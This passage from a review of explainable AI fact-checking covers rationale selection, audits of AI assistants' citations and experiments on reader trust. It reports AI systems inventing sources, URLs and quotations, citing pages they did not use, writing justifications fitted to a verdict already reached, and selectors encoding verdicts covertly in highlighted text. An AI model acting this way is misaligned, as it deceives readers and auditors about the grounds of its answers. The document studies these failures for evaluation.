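The advantage is largest for the most complex claims. Pan and colleagues limited every system to 20 examples from each dataset, so the results do not show how ProgramFC compares with verifiers trained on thousands of examples. The scores in the table are also based on a majority vote among five programs for each claim. A justification that shows only one of the five therefore describes only part of the procedure that produced the verdict. With just one program per claim, ProgramFC scored slightly lower in all four rows.

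### What the selection leaves unexplained

Jain and colleagues make clear that their guarantee establishes only which text the classifier used to reach its decision, not why the extractor chose that text or how the classifier interpreted it.

A verifier can misread evidence even when the right evidence has been selected. One FEVER claim stated that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, while the document referred to forced labour. Paranjape and colleagues' verifier labelled the claim Supported, and they suspect that it treated "unforced" and "forced" as equivalent. Highlighting the relevant sentence would show a reader which text the verifier used, but the reader would have to guess what went wrong.

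The selector is a bigger problem because it sees the full input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe what they call a Trojan explanation, in which the selector works out the verdict itself and uses the selection as a code. It might, for example, pass on the first sentence for Supported and the last for Refuted. The predictor could learn this code and ignore the words. The design would still meet every formal condition, since the predictor saw only the selected text, but a reader would learn nothing from the highlighted sentence about the reason for the verdict.

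To test whether such codes were possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a system's decisions from its masks alone, without any words. For the 2016 design, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of the time on four-topic news articles (chance is 25%). FRESH leaked less, with 54.2% and 35.4%. Training its parts separately probably helps, because the extractor never receives feedback from the final classifier. But the classifier can still learn any pattern the extractor happens to produce.

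Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that any predictor used a code. If negative reviews tended to put their criticism near the end, a selector that used no code would also choose different positions for different labels. The experiment does show that the masks contained information about the decision that a reader would not expect.

A selector can also control the verdict without a code. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a claim comes with the name of a news outlet that the system has learned to associate with false claims. The selector reaches a verdict of Refuted from the name, then passes on S5, the misleading sentence about a 1934 brochure for the newly opened bridge. The predictor outputs Refuted based on S5, but the selector chose S5 to fit the verdict it had already reached. The post-hoc rationalization remains, but the bottleneck has moved it from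 the written justification to the choice of evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector and suggest that training on human rationales can encourage it. Such training rewards the selector for choosing the sentences people would choose, even when something else predicts the label better. High agreement with annotators could therefore make the problem harder to notice. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes an "introspective" selector that, by design, predicts the label first and then uses its prediction to choose the rationale.

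Glockner and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because their model judges each sentence without seeing the others, so the content of one sentence cannot affect its judgement of another. But the model sees the claim each time, so an outlet's name attached to the claim could still affect every judgement. An auditor could test any of these systems by changing only the outlet's name and checking whether the selected sentences change.

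### What else reaches the predictor

The claim always passes through the bottleneck because the predictor has to compare it with the evidence. The predictor draws its verdict y from p(y | c, z), where c is the claim and z is the selected evidence, but the verdict need not depend on z. A language model that has memorized when the bridge opened could answer Supported whether it received S1 or S2. The guarantee would still hold, because the highlight would still be the only evidence the model received.

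Words in the claim that hint at the verdict can have the same effect. On the balanced FEVER test set, which pairs each claim with evidence for both verdicts, the one-sentence verifier had an F1 of 65.1 without rationale labels and 67.8 with them. BERT, which read the whole document, scored 64.5. All three scored about 90 on the ordinary test set. Restricting the verifier to one sentence therefore did almost nothing to stop it from relying on the wording of claims, even though it rarely chose the option of using no sentence.

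A bottleneck makes this problem easier to test. The predictor receives only the claim and the selected evidence, so researchers can replace the selection with irrelevant text and know that no other copy of the evidence remains. If the verdict stays the same, the selected evidence was not necessary for it. Developers could also train the predictor to answer Not Enough Information when the evidence is missing, as REAL does, and edit the evidence to test whether the predictor uses it.

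ProgramFC has the same weakness inside its functions. Verify uses FLAN-T5 to judge whether a simple claim is true, and in the system's closed-book mode the model answers entirely from memory. Even when the model receives documents, the program does not show which passage it used, if any. Guan and colleagues found that a version of FLAN-T5 could judge most FEVER claims correctly from memory but usually followed a supplied sentence that contradicted its memory, so an answer could come from either source. The program faithfully shows how the system combined fact_1 and fact_2, but not where either fact came from.

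### Proofs written to fit a verdict

ProoFVer's finite-state machine has no world knowledge and no access to the claim, so the operators alone determine its output. But the language model that writes the operators receives the claim and all the evidence. It could reach a verdict internally and then write operators that produce it. If S1 gave the year 1934 and the model recalled 1932, it could label the two dates as forward entailment, and the machine would return Supported.

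The way Krishna and colleagues created their training proofs could encourage this. FEVER has no proofs, so they aligned phrases in each claim with phrases in its evidence, then filled in operators from rules, dictionaries and databases. When an operator was still missing, they considered every possibility and kept those that led to the correct verdict, which in one example left two of six possible proofs. The model therefore learned partly from proofs fitted to a known answer.

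Knowing the verdict was not enough to produce good proofs, however. When the researchers chose arbitrarily among the remaining possibilities, the trained system was only 58.29% accurate on FEVER's development set. Its accuracy was 80.23% when they also used records of the location and meaning of each change annotators had made to the original sentences.

Test results also suggest that ProoFVer uses its sources. It was 81.70% accurate on the balanced FEVER test set without training on similar examples, while the next-best system scored 68.49%. A model that relied only on memory or on the wording of claims would score about 50%. This makes systematic rationalization unlikely, though an individual proof could still be a rationalization.

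When the evidence does not support the verdict, a fitted proof also has to contain a false step or omit something. One claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, while the evidence named him as its artist. ProoFVer matched "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by", labelled the pair as forward entailment, and returned Supported. It produced the same operators when the researchers deleted "mistakenly". A reader can see the mistake by comparing the two phrases, but would find it harder to spot in a fluent paragraph. However, when the evidence supports the verdict, a proof written from memory can be identical to one written from the evidence.

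### Deciding first and checking afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating highlighted text only as evidence for the decision, and no longer claiming that it caused the decision. In their method, predict-select-verify, the predictor first reaches a verdict from the full input. A selector then looks for text that supports the verdict, and the system checks that the predictor would reach the same verdict from that text alone. The explanation can't reduce accuracy, because the verdict comes before it.

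This may be enough for a reader who wants a checkable argument about one claim. It is less useful to an auditor, because the final check is a version of the sufficiency test, which a predictor that relies on memory can also pass.

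## Audits of invented and misattributed evidence

People outside an AI company can compare its assistant's answers with the sources it cites, even though they cannot rebuild the assistant with a bottleneck and usually cannot control which documents it reads. This kind of audit tests whether justifications are grounded, and it works on any system that shows its sources.

### Four kinds of error

The examples below use the bridge evidence. S1 gives the opening date, S2 describes the traffic and S3 names the builder. The last row adds S5, the misleading sentence about a 1934 brochure for the newly opened bridge.

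| Error | Example of a justification | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "S9 gives the opening year as 1932." | The evidence has no S9 |
| Real source, unsupported statement | "According to S3, Dorman Long finished the bridge ahead of schedule." | S3 names the builder but does not mention a schedule |
| True statement, wrong passage | "A British firm built the bridge (S1)." | This information is in S3 |
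| Omission that reverses the meaning | "The bridge opened in 1934, when a brochure advertised it as newly opened (S5)." | The brochure is real, but S1 dates the opening to 1932 |

A program can often detect an invented source by searching for the document or opening the link. Someone has to read the cited passage to find an unsupported statement, and read the other passages too to find where a misattributed statement came from. Omissions are the hardest to detect because every sentence in the justification may be accurate, so audits probably undercount them.

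A justification that cites an invented source is ungrounded, and the citation is also unfaithful, because a document that does not exist cannot have influenced the verdict. The other errors are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, since a verifier that misdescribes S3 may have misread it and accurately reported that misreading.

A clean audit proves nothing about what caused the verdict, since a verifier can cite S1 correctly without having used it.

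### Nine error types and multi-agent debate

Kim and colleagues classified errors more finely. One claim in their data credits the comedian Jeff Foxworthy with a list of political jokes. Fact-checkers had found no credible evidence that he wrote it, and users on web forums credited someone named Fritz Edmunds. Six of the nine error types combine what the explanation gets wrong with how it departs from the evidence:

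| Subject of the error | Distorts the evidence | Adds to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name, number or date | A forum credited "Fritz Foxworthy" | A forum credited Elon Musk |
| Event | Fact-checkers found no evidence that anyone had credited Edmunds | Foxworthy discovered that Edmunds had written the jokes |
| Description | Fact-checkers found "the original user" who credited Edmunds | Fact-checkers found "a mysterious user" who credited Edmunds |

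The other three types are faulty reasoning, overgeneralization and irrelevant evidence. No type covers omissions, so an explanation that left out the most important contrary fact could be marked as having no errors.

The claims came from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that each require several pieces of evidence. GPT-3.5 received a claim, its correct label and the evidence, and wrote an explanation. Crowd workers then checked explanations of 20 claims from each of four methods:

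| Method | Explanations without errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 4 of 20 | 25 |
| Chain of thought | 1 of 20 | 42 |
| Self-refinement | 4 of 20 | 32 |
| Multi-agent debate | 6 of 20 | 17 |

Kim and colleagues state that 80% of the explanations from the simple prompt, or 16 explanations, contained hallucinated details. This overstates how often the model invented something, because a true but irrelevant sentence was also counted as an error.

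In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model criticise an explanation before another copy rewrites it:

1. One debater looks for errors using the list of nine types, and another looks for errors without it.
2. Each debater reads the other's criticisms and revises its own.
3. A judge decides whether the two now agree. If they do not, they revise again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. A refiner rewrites the explanation using both sets of criticisms.

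Debate produced the fewest errors, but out of 20 explanations, only two more were error-free than with the simple prompt. The study's own example also suggests that some of the criticism was misplaced, because it led to two changes that didn't correct any false statement about the source. The original explanation correctly said that the claim "suggests" Foxworthy wrote the list. Both debaters eventually called this an error, and the refiner changed it to "falsely suggests". The debaters also objected that "no credible evidence" was too definitive, so the refiner added "as of now".

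Automatic scoring missed most of the problems. GPT-4 Turbo gave every method an average of at least 4.70 out of 5, although the crowd workers found errors in most explanations. Its scores had a correlation of at most 0.15 with theirs. Debate scored highest in two of the four versions of this test, and in both, GPT-4 Turbo received the same list of error types that one debater had used.

These models are now obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest. The design of the experiment still matters because the researchers supplied the verdict. Even GPT-3.5's error-free explanations were therefore post-hoc rationalizations of a verdict the model had not reached itself.

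### Hiding citations and restoring them

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, developed an audit for text with citations, called citation masking and recovery. It has three steps:

1. Researchers choose one piece of evidence and remove every citation of it from the explanation.
2. Annotators read the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the altered explanation, then choose all the sentences that should cite that piece. They may choose none.
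3. Researchers compare the annotators' choices with the original citations.

Suppose a justification reads: "The bridge opened in March 1932 [S1]. It carries trains and cars [S2]. A British firm built it [S1]." After researchers remove both citations of S1, a careful annotator would restore only the first, because S1 does not support the last sentence. Precision, the share of the annotator's choices that match the original citations, is 1. The wrong citation reduces recall, the share of the original citations that the annotator restores, to 0.5. This lowers F1, which combines precision and recall, to 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

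Annotators see the whole explanation, so they know that "it" means the bridge. Many automatic methods compare each sentence with a passage in isolation and lose this context. But the test can penalise sound citations when evidence overlaps. If S4 also gave the year, and one sentence of a justification cited S4 for the year while another cited S1 for the exact day, an annotator might reasonably choose both sentences for S1.

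The study used 100 PolitiHop claims and three models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. As in the earlier study, the models received the correct verdict and explained it. Either people or the model itself had chosen the evidence beforehand. The table reports a test in which human annotators and GPT-4 each tried to restore the citations of one piece of evidence per claim.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Who chose the evidence | F1 with human annotators | F1 with GPT-4 as annotator |
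|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | People | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 2 | People | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 2 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that evidence chosen by people leads to better citations. The human annotators' results do not support this, and for GPT-4's explanations they suggest the opposite. The conclusion is based on a larger automatic test, which hid the citations to each piece of evidence in turn. With GPT-4 as the annotator, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.67 with evidence chosen by people and 0.60 with evidence chosen by GPT-4.

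By that test, 31% of GPT-4's explanations were "fully attributed" when people chose the evidence and 9% when GPT-4 chose it. An explanation needed an F1 of only 0.6 to pass, so those that passed could still contain wrong citations. The comparison also favours shorter lists of evidence. People chose an average of 3.2 passages per claim and GPT-4 chose 5.1, and GPT-4 was told to use them all. If each passage had the same independent chance of passing, the extra passages alone would lower the share from 31% to about 15%.

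The choice of annotator also made a large difference. Given the same GPT-4 explanations with human-selected evidence, the model Mistral labeled 19% as fully attributed, while GPT-3.5 labeled 66%.

Xing and colleagues measured how closely automatic annotators agreed with people using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.65, the other LLMs scored between 0.51 and 0.59, and two models that judged whether a passage implied an isolated sentence scored 0.34 and 0.29. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers pooled five people's answers and treated all wrongly chosen sentences as the same answer. GPT-4 could therefore choose a different wrong sentence from the one people chose and still count as agreeing with them.

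Even so, LLMs seem better at matching sentences to a passage than at scoring a whole explanation out of five, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Kim and colleagues' study. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models and measures of agreement.

### How AI assistants cite the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of systems that people actually use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and most broadcasters translated them into their own language.

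Journalists rated 2,709 answers on whether the cited sources supported the answers' statements, and on accuracy, context and the handling of opinion. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing issues | Significant issues of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
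| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the answers with significant sourcing issues, and excluding it would lower the overall rate from 31% to about 18%. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Sourcing issues include missing and unverifiable sources, so 31% is not the rate at which assistants invented or misread sources.

The wording of the questions probably affected Gemini's result. Each broadcaster added an instruction to use its own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources in 54% of its answers, often using phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the instruction by naming the broadcaster without using its material. People who ask questions without such an instruction might see this problem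 less often.

The audit found examples of all four kinds of error. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave Norway's NRK links to pages that had never existed, some of them apparently on NRK's own site. NRK worried that readers might think it had deleted articles on controversial subjects. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, citing an SRF article that described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited a statement about climate change to CBC but linked to an NPR article.

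An answer can also change a source's meaning by leaving out what kind of source it is. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were serious reporting. It linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer. On the same question, Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made it. A verifier would make the same mistake if it labeled a claim Refuted because it found no evidence.

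Some assistants added sources they did not appear to use. In an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Finland's Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that create an impression of research without supporting the answer.

Direct quotations were not always grounded in sources either. Of the 1,053 answers that contained them, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations. In one answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed invented quotations to the city council and a trade union, and altered a real one from the union's leader.

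The evaluators were well placed to recognise errors about their own reporting, though they also had a stake in how assistants treated it. Checking a single answer could take several hours, so few readers are likely to check as thoroughly.

A comparison with an earlier BBC study suggests some improvement. Between December 2024 and the 2025 test, significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10% of Copilot's answers to BBC questions, but stayed at about 47% of Gemini's. However, the later questions were less likely to concern rapidly developing stories, which are difficult for assistants, and the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

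The companies have since released newer models, so the 2025 rates do not describe today's assistants, but the rates are still cited. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated them in July 2026 in a report on an EBU event.

### Finding the source of a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its report in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), covers eight tools and 200 articles from 20 publishers. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that, when entered into an ordinary Google search, returned the original article in the first three results.

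The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Grok 3 produced 154 citations that led to error pages. In some cases it identified the right article but gave a URL that did not exist. It may have generated a likely URL instead of copying one from a page it had found. Perplexity Pro sometimes linked to copies of *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites, an error that matters more to publishers than to readers, who could still check the text.

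These rates should not be applied to fact-checking. Identifying an excerpt is a different task from explaining a verdict, and a system that retrieves its evidence first can copy the web address from its own records. The researchers also ran each query only once, and some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites. The test is mainly evidence that these tools can invent specific, well-formatted citations, and that they seldom warn users when they are unsure.

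### Fact-checks on social media

On the social network X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* gives a lower estimate of almost 1.4 million.

Grok replies quickly, often where no human check is available. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, and 84.4% of the posts had no Community Note, a short correction written by volunteer contributors. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 69,157 posts, also found limited overlap between Grok and Community Notes. Readers who want to check a reply therefore usually have to examine its sources themselves.

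Figures on use and tests of verdicts do not measure how well the sources chatbots cite support their replies. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false information online, to write 30 questions based on recent falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time on average. A chatbot could debunk a falsehood correctly and still cite a page that did not support its answer.

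Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models predicted which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received, and they did better when given carefully selected evidence. This suggests that the evidence influenced some verdicts, but an average gain cannot show which ones.

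DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected Grok's replies to repeated requests about one post, an AI-generated video that appeared to show damage at an airport in Tel Aviv. Before the post had a Community Note, 31% of the replies said the video showed such damage. After contributors added a note, Grok began citing it and answered more accurately.

That change is better evidence that Grok used the note than a correct citation alone would be, but other information about the video may have appeared at the same time. To control for this, auditors would add or remove the note while keeping the other sources fixed, as in a hint test.

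## Experiments on how explanations change readers' trust

Experiments can show how readers respond to the errors an audit finds in a justification. Researchers give people different kinds of help with the same claims. They usually measure accuracy (the share of claims people judge correctly) and reliance (how often people go along with the system's verdict). Following a wrong verdict is called overreliance.

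### Right and wrong verdicts

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with search results. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged 20 claims from FoolMeTwice as true or false. Depending on the condition, they saw the claim alone or with one of the following: ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation ChatGPT had written after reading those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two explanations arguing for opposite verdicts.

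People were 59% accurate with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. On these averages the explanation looks like the better tool, but ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims in the test set, and the results were very different for those claims:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
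|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Paragraphs | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Two opposing explanations | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The claims ChatGPT got wrong were probably harder, since people without help also did worse on them. But a wrong explanation lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew too little about the subject to question it.

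Whether explanations beat paragraphs overall depends on how often the system is right. If a is the share of correct verdicts and the rates in the table stay the same, explanations lead to higher accuracy when:

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

This holds when a is above about 0.70. A more accurate system could therefore help readers on average and still mislead most of them whenever it is wrong. The rates might also change, because people may check less carefully once they learn that a system is usually right.

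DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT's fact-checks on 2,159 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, people saw no fact-check, a fact-check from ChatGPT, a fact-check written by a person, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check.

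ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

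The harm came from ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain answers. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure, although the second result depends on only two headlines. The comparison with human fact-checks is also uneven, because the human ones always gave a definite and correct verdict, and DeVerna and colleagues collected the responses to them a year later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would trust a human's explanation more than an identical one from ChatGPT.

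### How much the explanation adds to the verdict

In both experiments, people who read ChatGPT's explanation also learned its verdict. The drop from 0.49 to 0.35 may therefore come mostly from the wrong verdict, with the explanation adding little. Researchers would need a group that sees only the verdict to separate the two effects, and neither experiment had one.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation.

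A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or about 30% of the total effect in each case.

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than right ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. But part of the difference could come from the rating scale, since someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point but down three.

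Explanations that did not logically support their verdict were 0.35 points less persuasive for false headlines. One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase in belief, but the coefficient is negative and the heading above that sentence describes a decrease. The trivia results need more caution because one of the paper's own examples has its labels reversed. The "honest" explanation says that an aeroplane's black box is black, and the "deceptive" one says that it is orange, which is correct. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines.

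In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

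| What came with the answer | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. The increase for wrong answers was small, but agreement with them was already high without explanations, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Many participants would have given the same wrong answers without Theta, so agreement overstates how much they relied on it.

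### Sources and visible contradictions

Links had a more useful effect than explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases that had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were 37% accurate, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This comparison wasn't randomised, and people who open links may be more careful anyway.

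The links helped even though they revealed nothing about Theta's reasoning. The researchers had ChatGPT write the answers and explanations, then added links that another system, Perplexity, had found for the same question, so the linked pages played no part in producing the answers. The links were useful because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They also made answers look better justified. For correct answers without an explanation, adding links raised the average justification rating from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7. Readers who trust an answer more because it has links, but don't open them, could be misled by the invented and irrelevant citations that auditors have found in real assistants.

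Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not add these contradictions on purpose, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions themselves.

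Si and colleagues' participants relied on similar clues. Of the people who reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, 40.7% said they had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim." When people also had the Wikipedia paragraphs, 63.5% of these correct verdicts came from the paragraphs and 15.9% from noticing a contradiction.

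### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each used a fact-checking tool to assess eight claims from DRUID. For each claim, they saw a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B with its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, written with the CLUE method. Instead of an explanation, a control group read a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

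| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Control | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the verdict. But people who read verdict explanations used wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often than the control group, close to the 4.6-point increase that explanations without links produced in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one this small.

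Written explanations had a much clearer effect on reading. Participants who saw them were far less likely to open all the evidence, probably because the explanation had already summarised it. This saves time when the summary is good, but if an explanation leaves out a contrary fact, readers would also be less likely to find it themselves.

Everyone in this experiment could open the evidence, so there was no comparison group to show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. The data on trust are also hard to interpret. The researchers report a correlation of 0.43 between trust in the system and use of its verdicts across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. Both can be right only if the groups differed considerably in trust, and the researchers found no such difference.

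### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Evidence available | What people decided | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Ten paragraphs, in two of the five conditions | Is the claim true or false? | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues | Three links, with half of the answers | Which of two answers is right? | 50% |
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents on the same screen | Use the verdict or do more research? | 50% |
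| Danry and colleagues | None | How true is the statement, from 1 to 5? | 50% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | None | Do you believe the headline? Would you share it? | 10%, with another 38% unsure |

Access to evidence explains part of the difference. People opened documents on the same screen much more readily than links to other websites. But readers who have the evidence may not use it well. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people given both the paragraphs and a wrong explanation were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for those given only the paragraphs. The group given both had just 16 participants, so the gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that the paragraphs cancelled out the explanation's effect.

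The wording of the task may matter just as much. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and sees the system's verdict of Supported, will answer "true" if asked whether the claim is true or false. That counts as relying on the system. If asked whether to use the verdict or do more research before publishing it, the same reader may well choose research. Warren and colleagues originally asked participants whether claims were true or false, but changed the question after people in early trials concentrated on the evidence and ignored the system. Their lower rate of overreliance may therefore come partly from letting people choose more research when they were unsure.

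The experiments also differ in how they define "wrong". Si and colleagues counted an explanation as right if its verdict was right, without judging its reasoning. Danry and colleagues separated reasoning from verdict to some extent by checking whether each explanation logically supported its verdict. In all of these experiments, though, wrong advice means a wrong verdict, usually with an explanation that argues for it. They therefore show how readily readers accept a system's wrong verdicts, but provide much less evidence about how readers respond when the verdict is right and the explanation misreports how the system reached it.

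### Rationalizations on both sides of the comparison

None of these experiments varies faithfulness separately from the verdict and the text. Kim and colleagues say they use "explanation" to mean an account of why an answer is correct, without assuming it describes how the model found the answer.

In one study, researchers gave ChatGPT each answer in advance and asked why it was correct, even when it was wrong. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, an earlier model, complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The "honest" explanations were therefore as much post-hoc rationalizations as the "deceptive" ones, and differed only in arguing for the right verdict.

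The opposing explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment were not faithful, since ChatGPT wrote each one to defend a verdict it had been given. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated this, while the one against it correctly placed him fifth. People who read such pairs were about as accurate as those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. Explanations can evidently help readers judge a claim without being faithful, which fits Fok and Weld's argument that what matters for a single decision is whether the reader can check it.

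Warren and colleagues edited their verdict explanations so that each began by stating which parts of the evidence had "the most impact" on the system's verdict, which is a claim about faithfulness. But they did not compare explanations for which this claim was true with others for which it was false. Participants may have believed the claim, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed if it was wrong.

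### What one justification can reveal

In these experiments, readers caught mistakes by spotting contradictions, gaps in the logic or mismatches with the evidence, none of which are present in a well-grounded rationalization.

Suppose a verifier takes its verdict from the evidence for 60% of claims and from memory for the other 40%. A reader sees the justification "S1 gives the opening date as March 1932", opens S1 and finds the date there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the verdict came from the evidence is now:

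0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b)

Here a is the probability that the verifier writes a correct citation like this one when it used the evidence, and b is the probability that it does so when it used memory. If a and b are equal, the probability that the verifier used the evidence stays at 60%, and checking S1 gives the reader no information about faithfulness. If a is 0.98 and b is 0.90, that probability rises only to 62%.

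Readers would learn far more from a substitution test, such as changing the date in S1 and running the verifier again. Suppose the verdict would stay at Supported 10% of the time if the verifier had used the evidence and 90% of the time if it had used memory. If the verdict does stay at Supported, the probability that it came from the evidence falls from 60% to 14%. Readers of a published fact-check usually can't make such an edit.

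A faithful explanation can be easier to reject. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Readers can do this only if the explanation includes the errors that led to the verdict.

### An experiment on faithfulness alone

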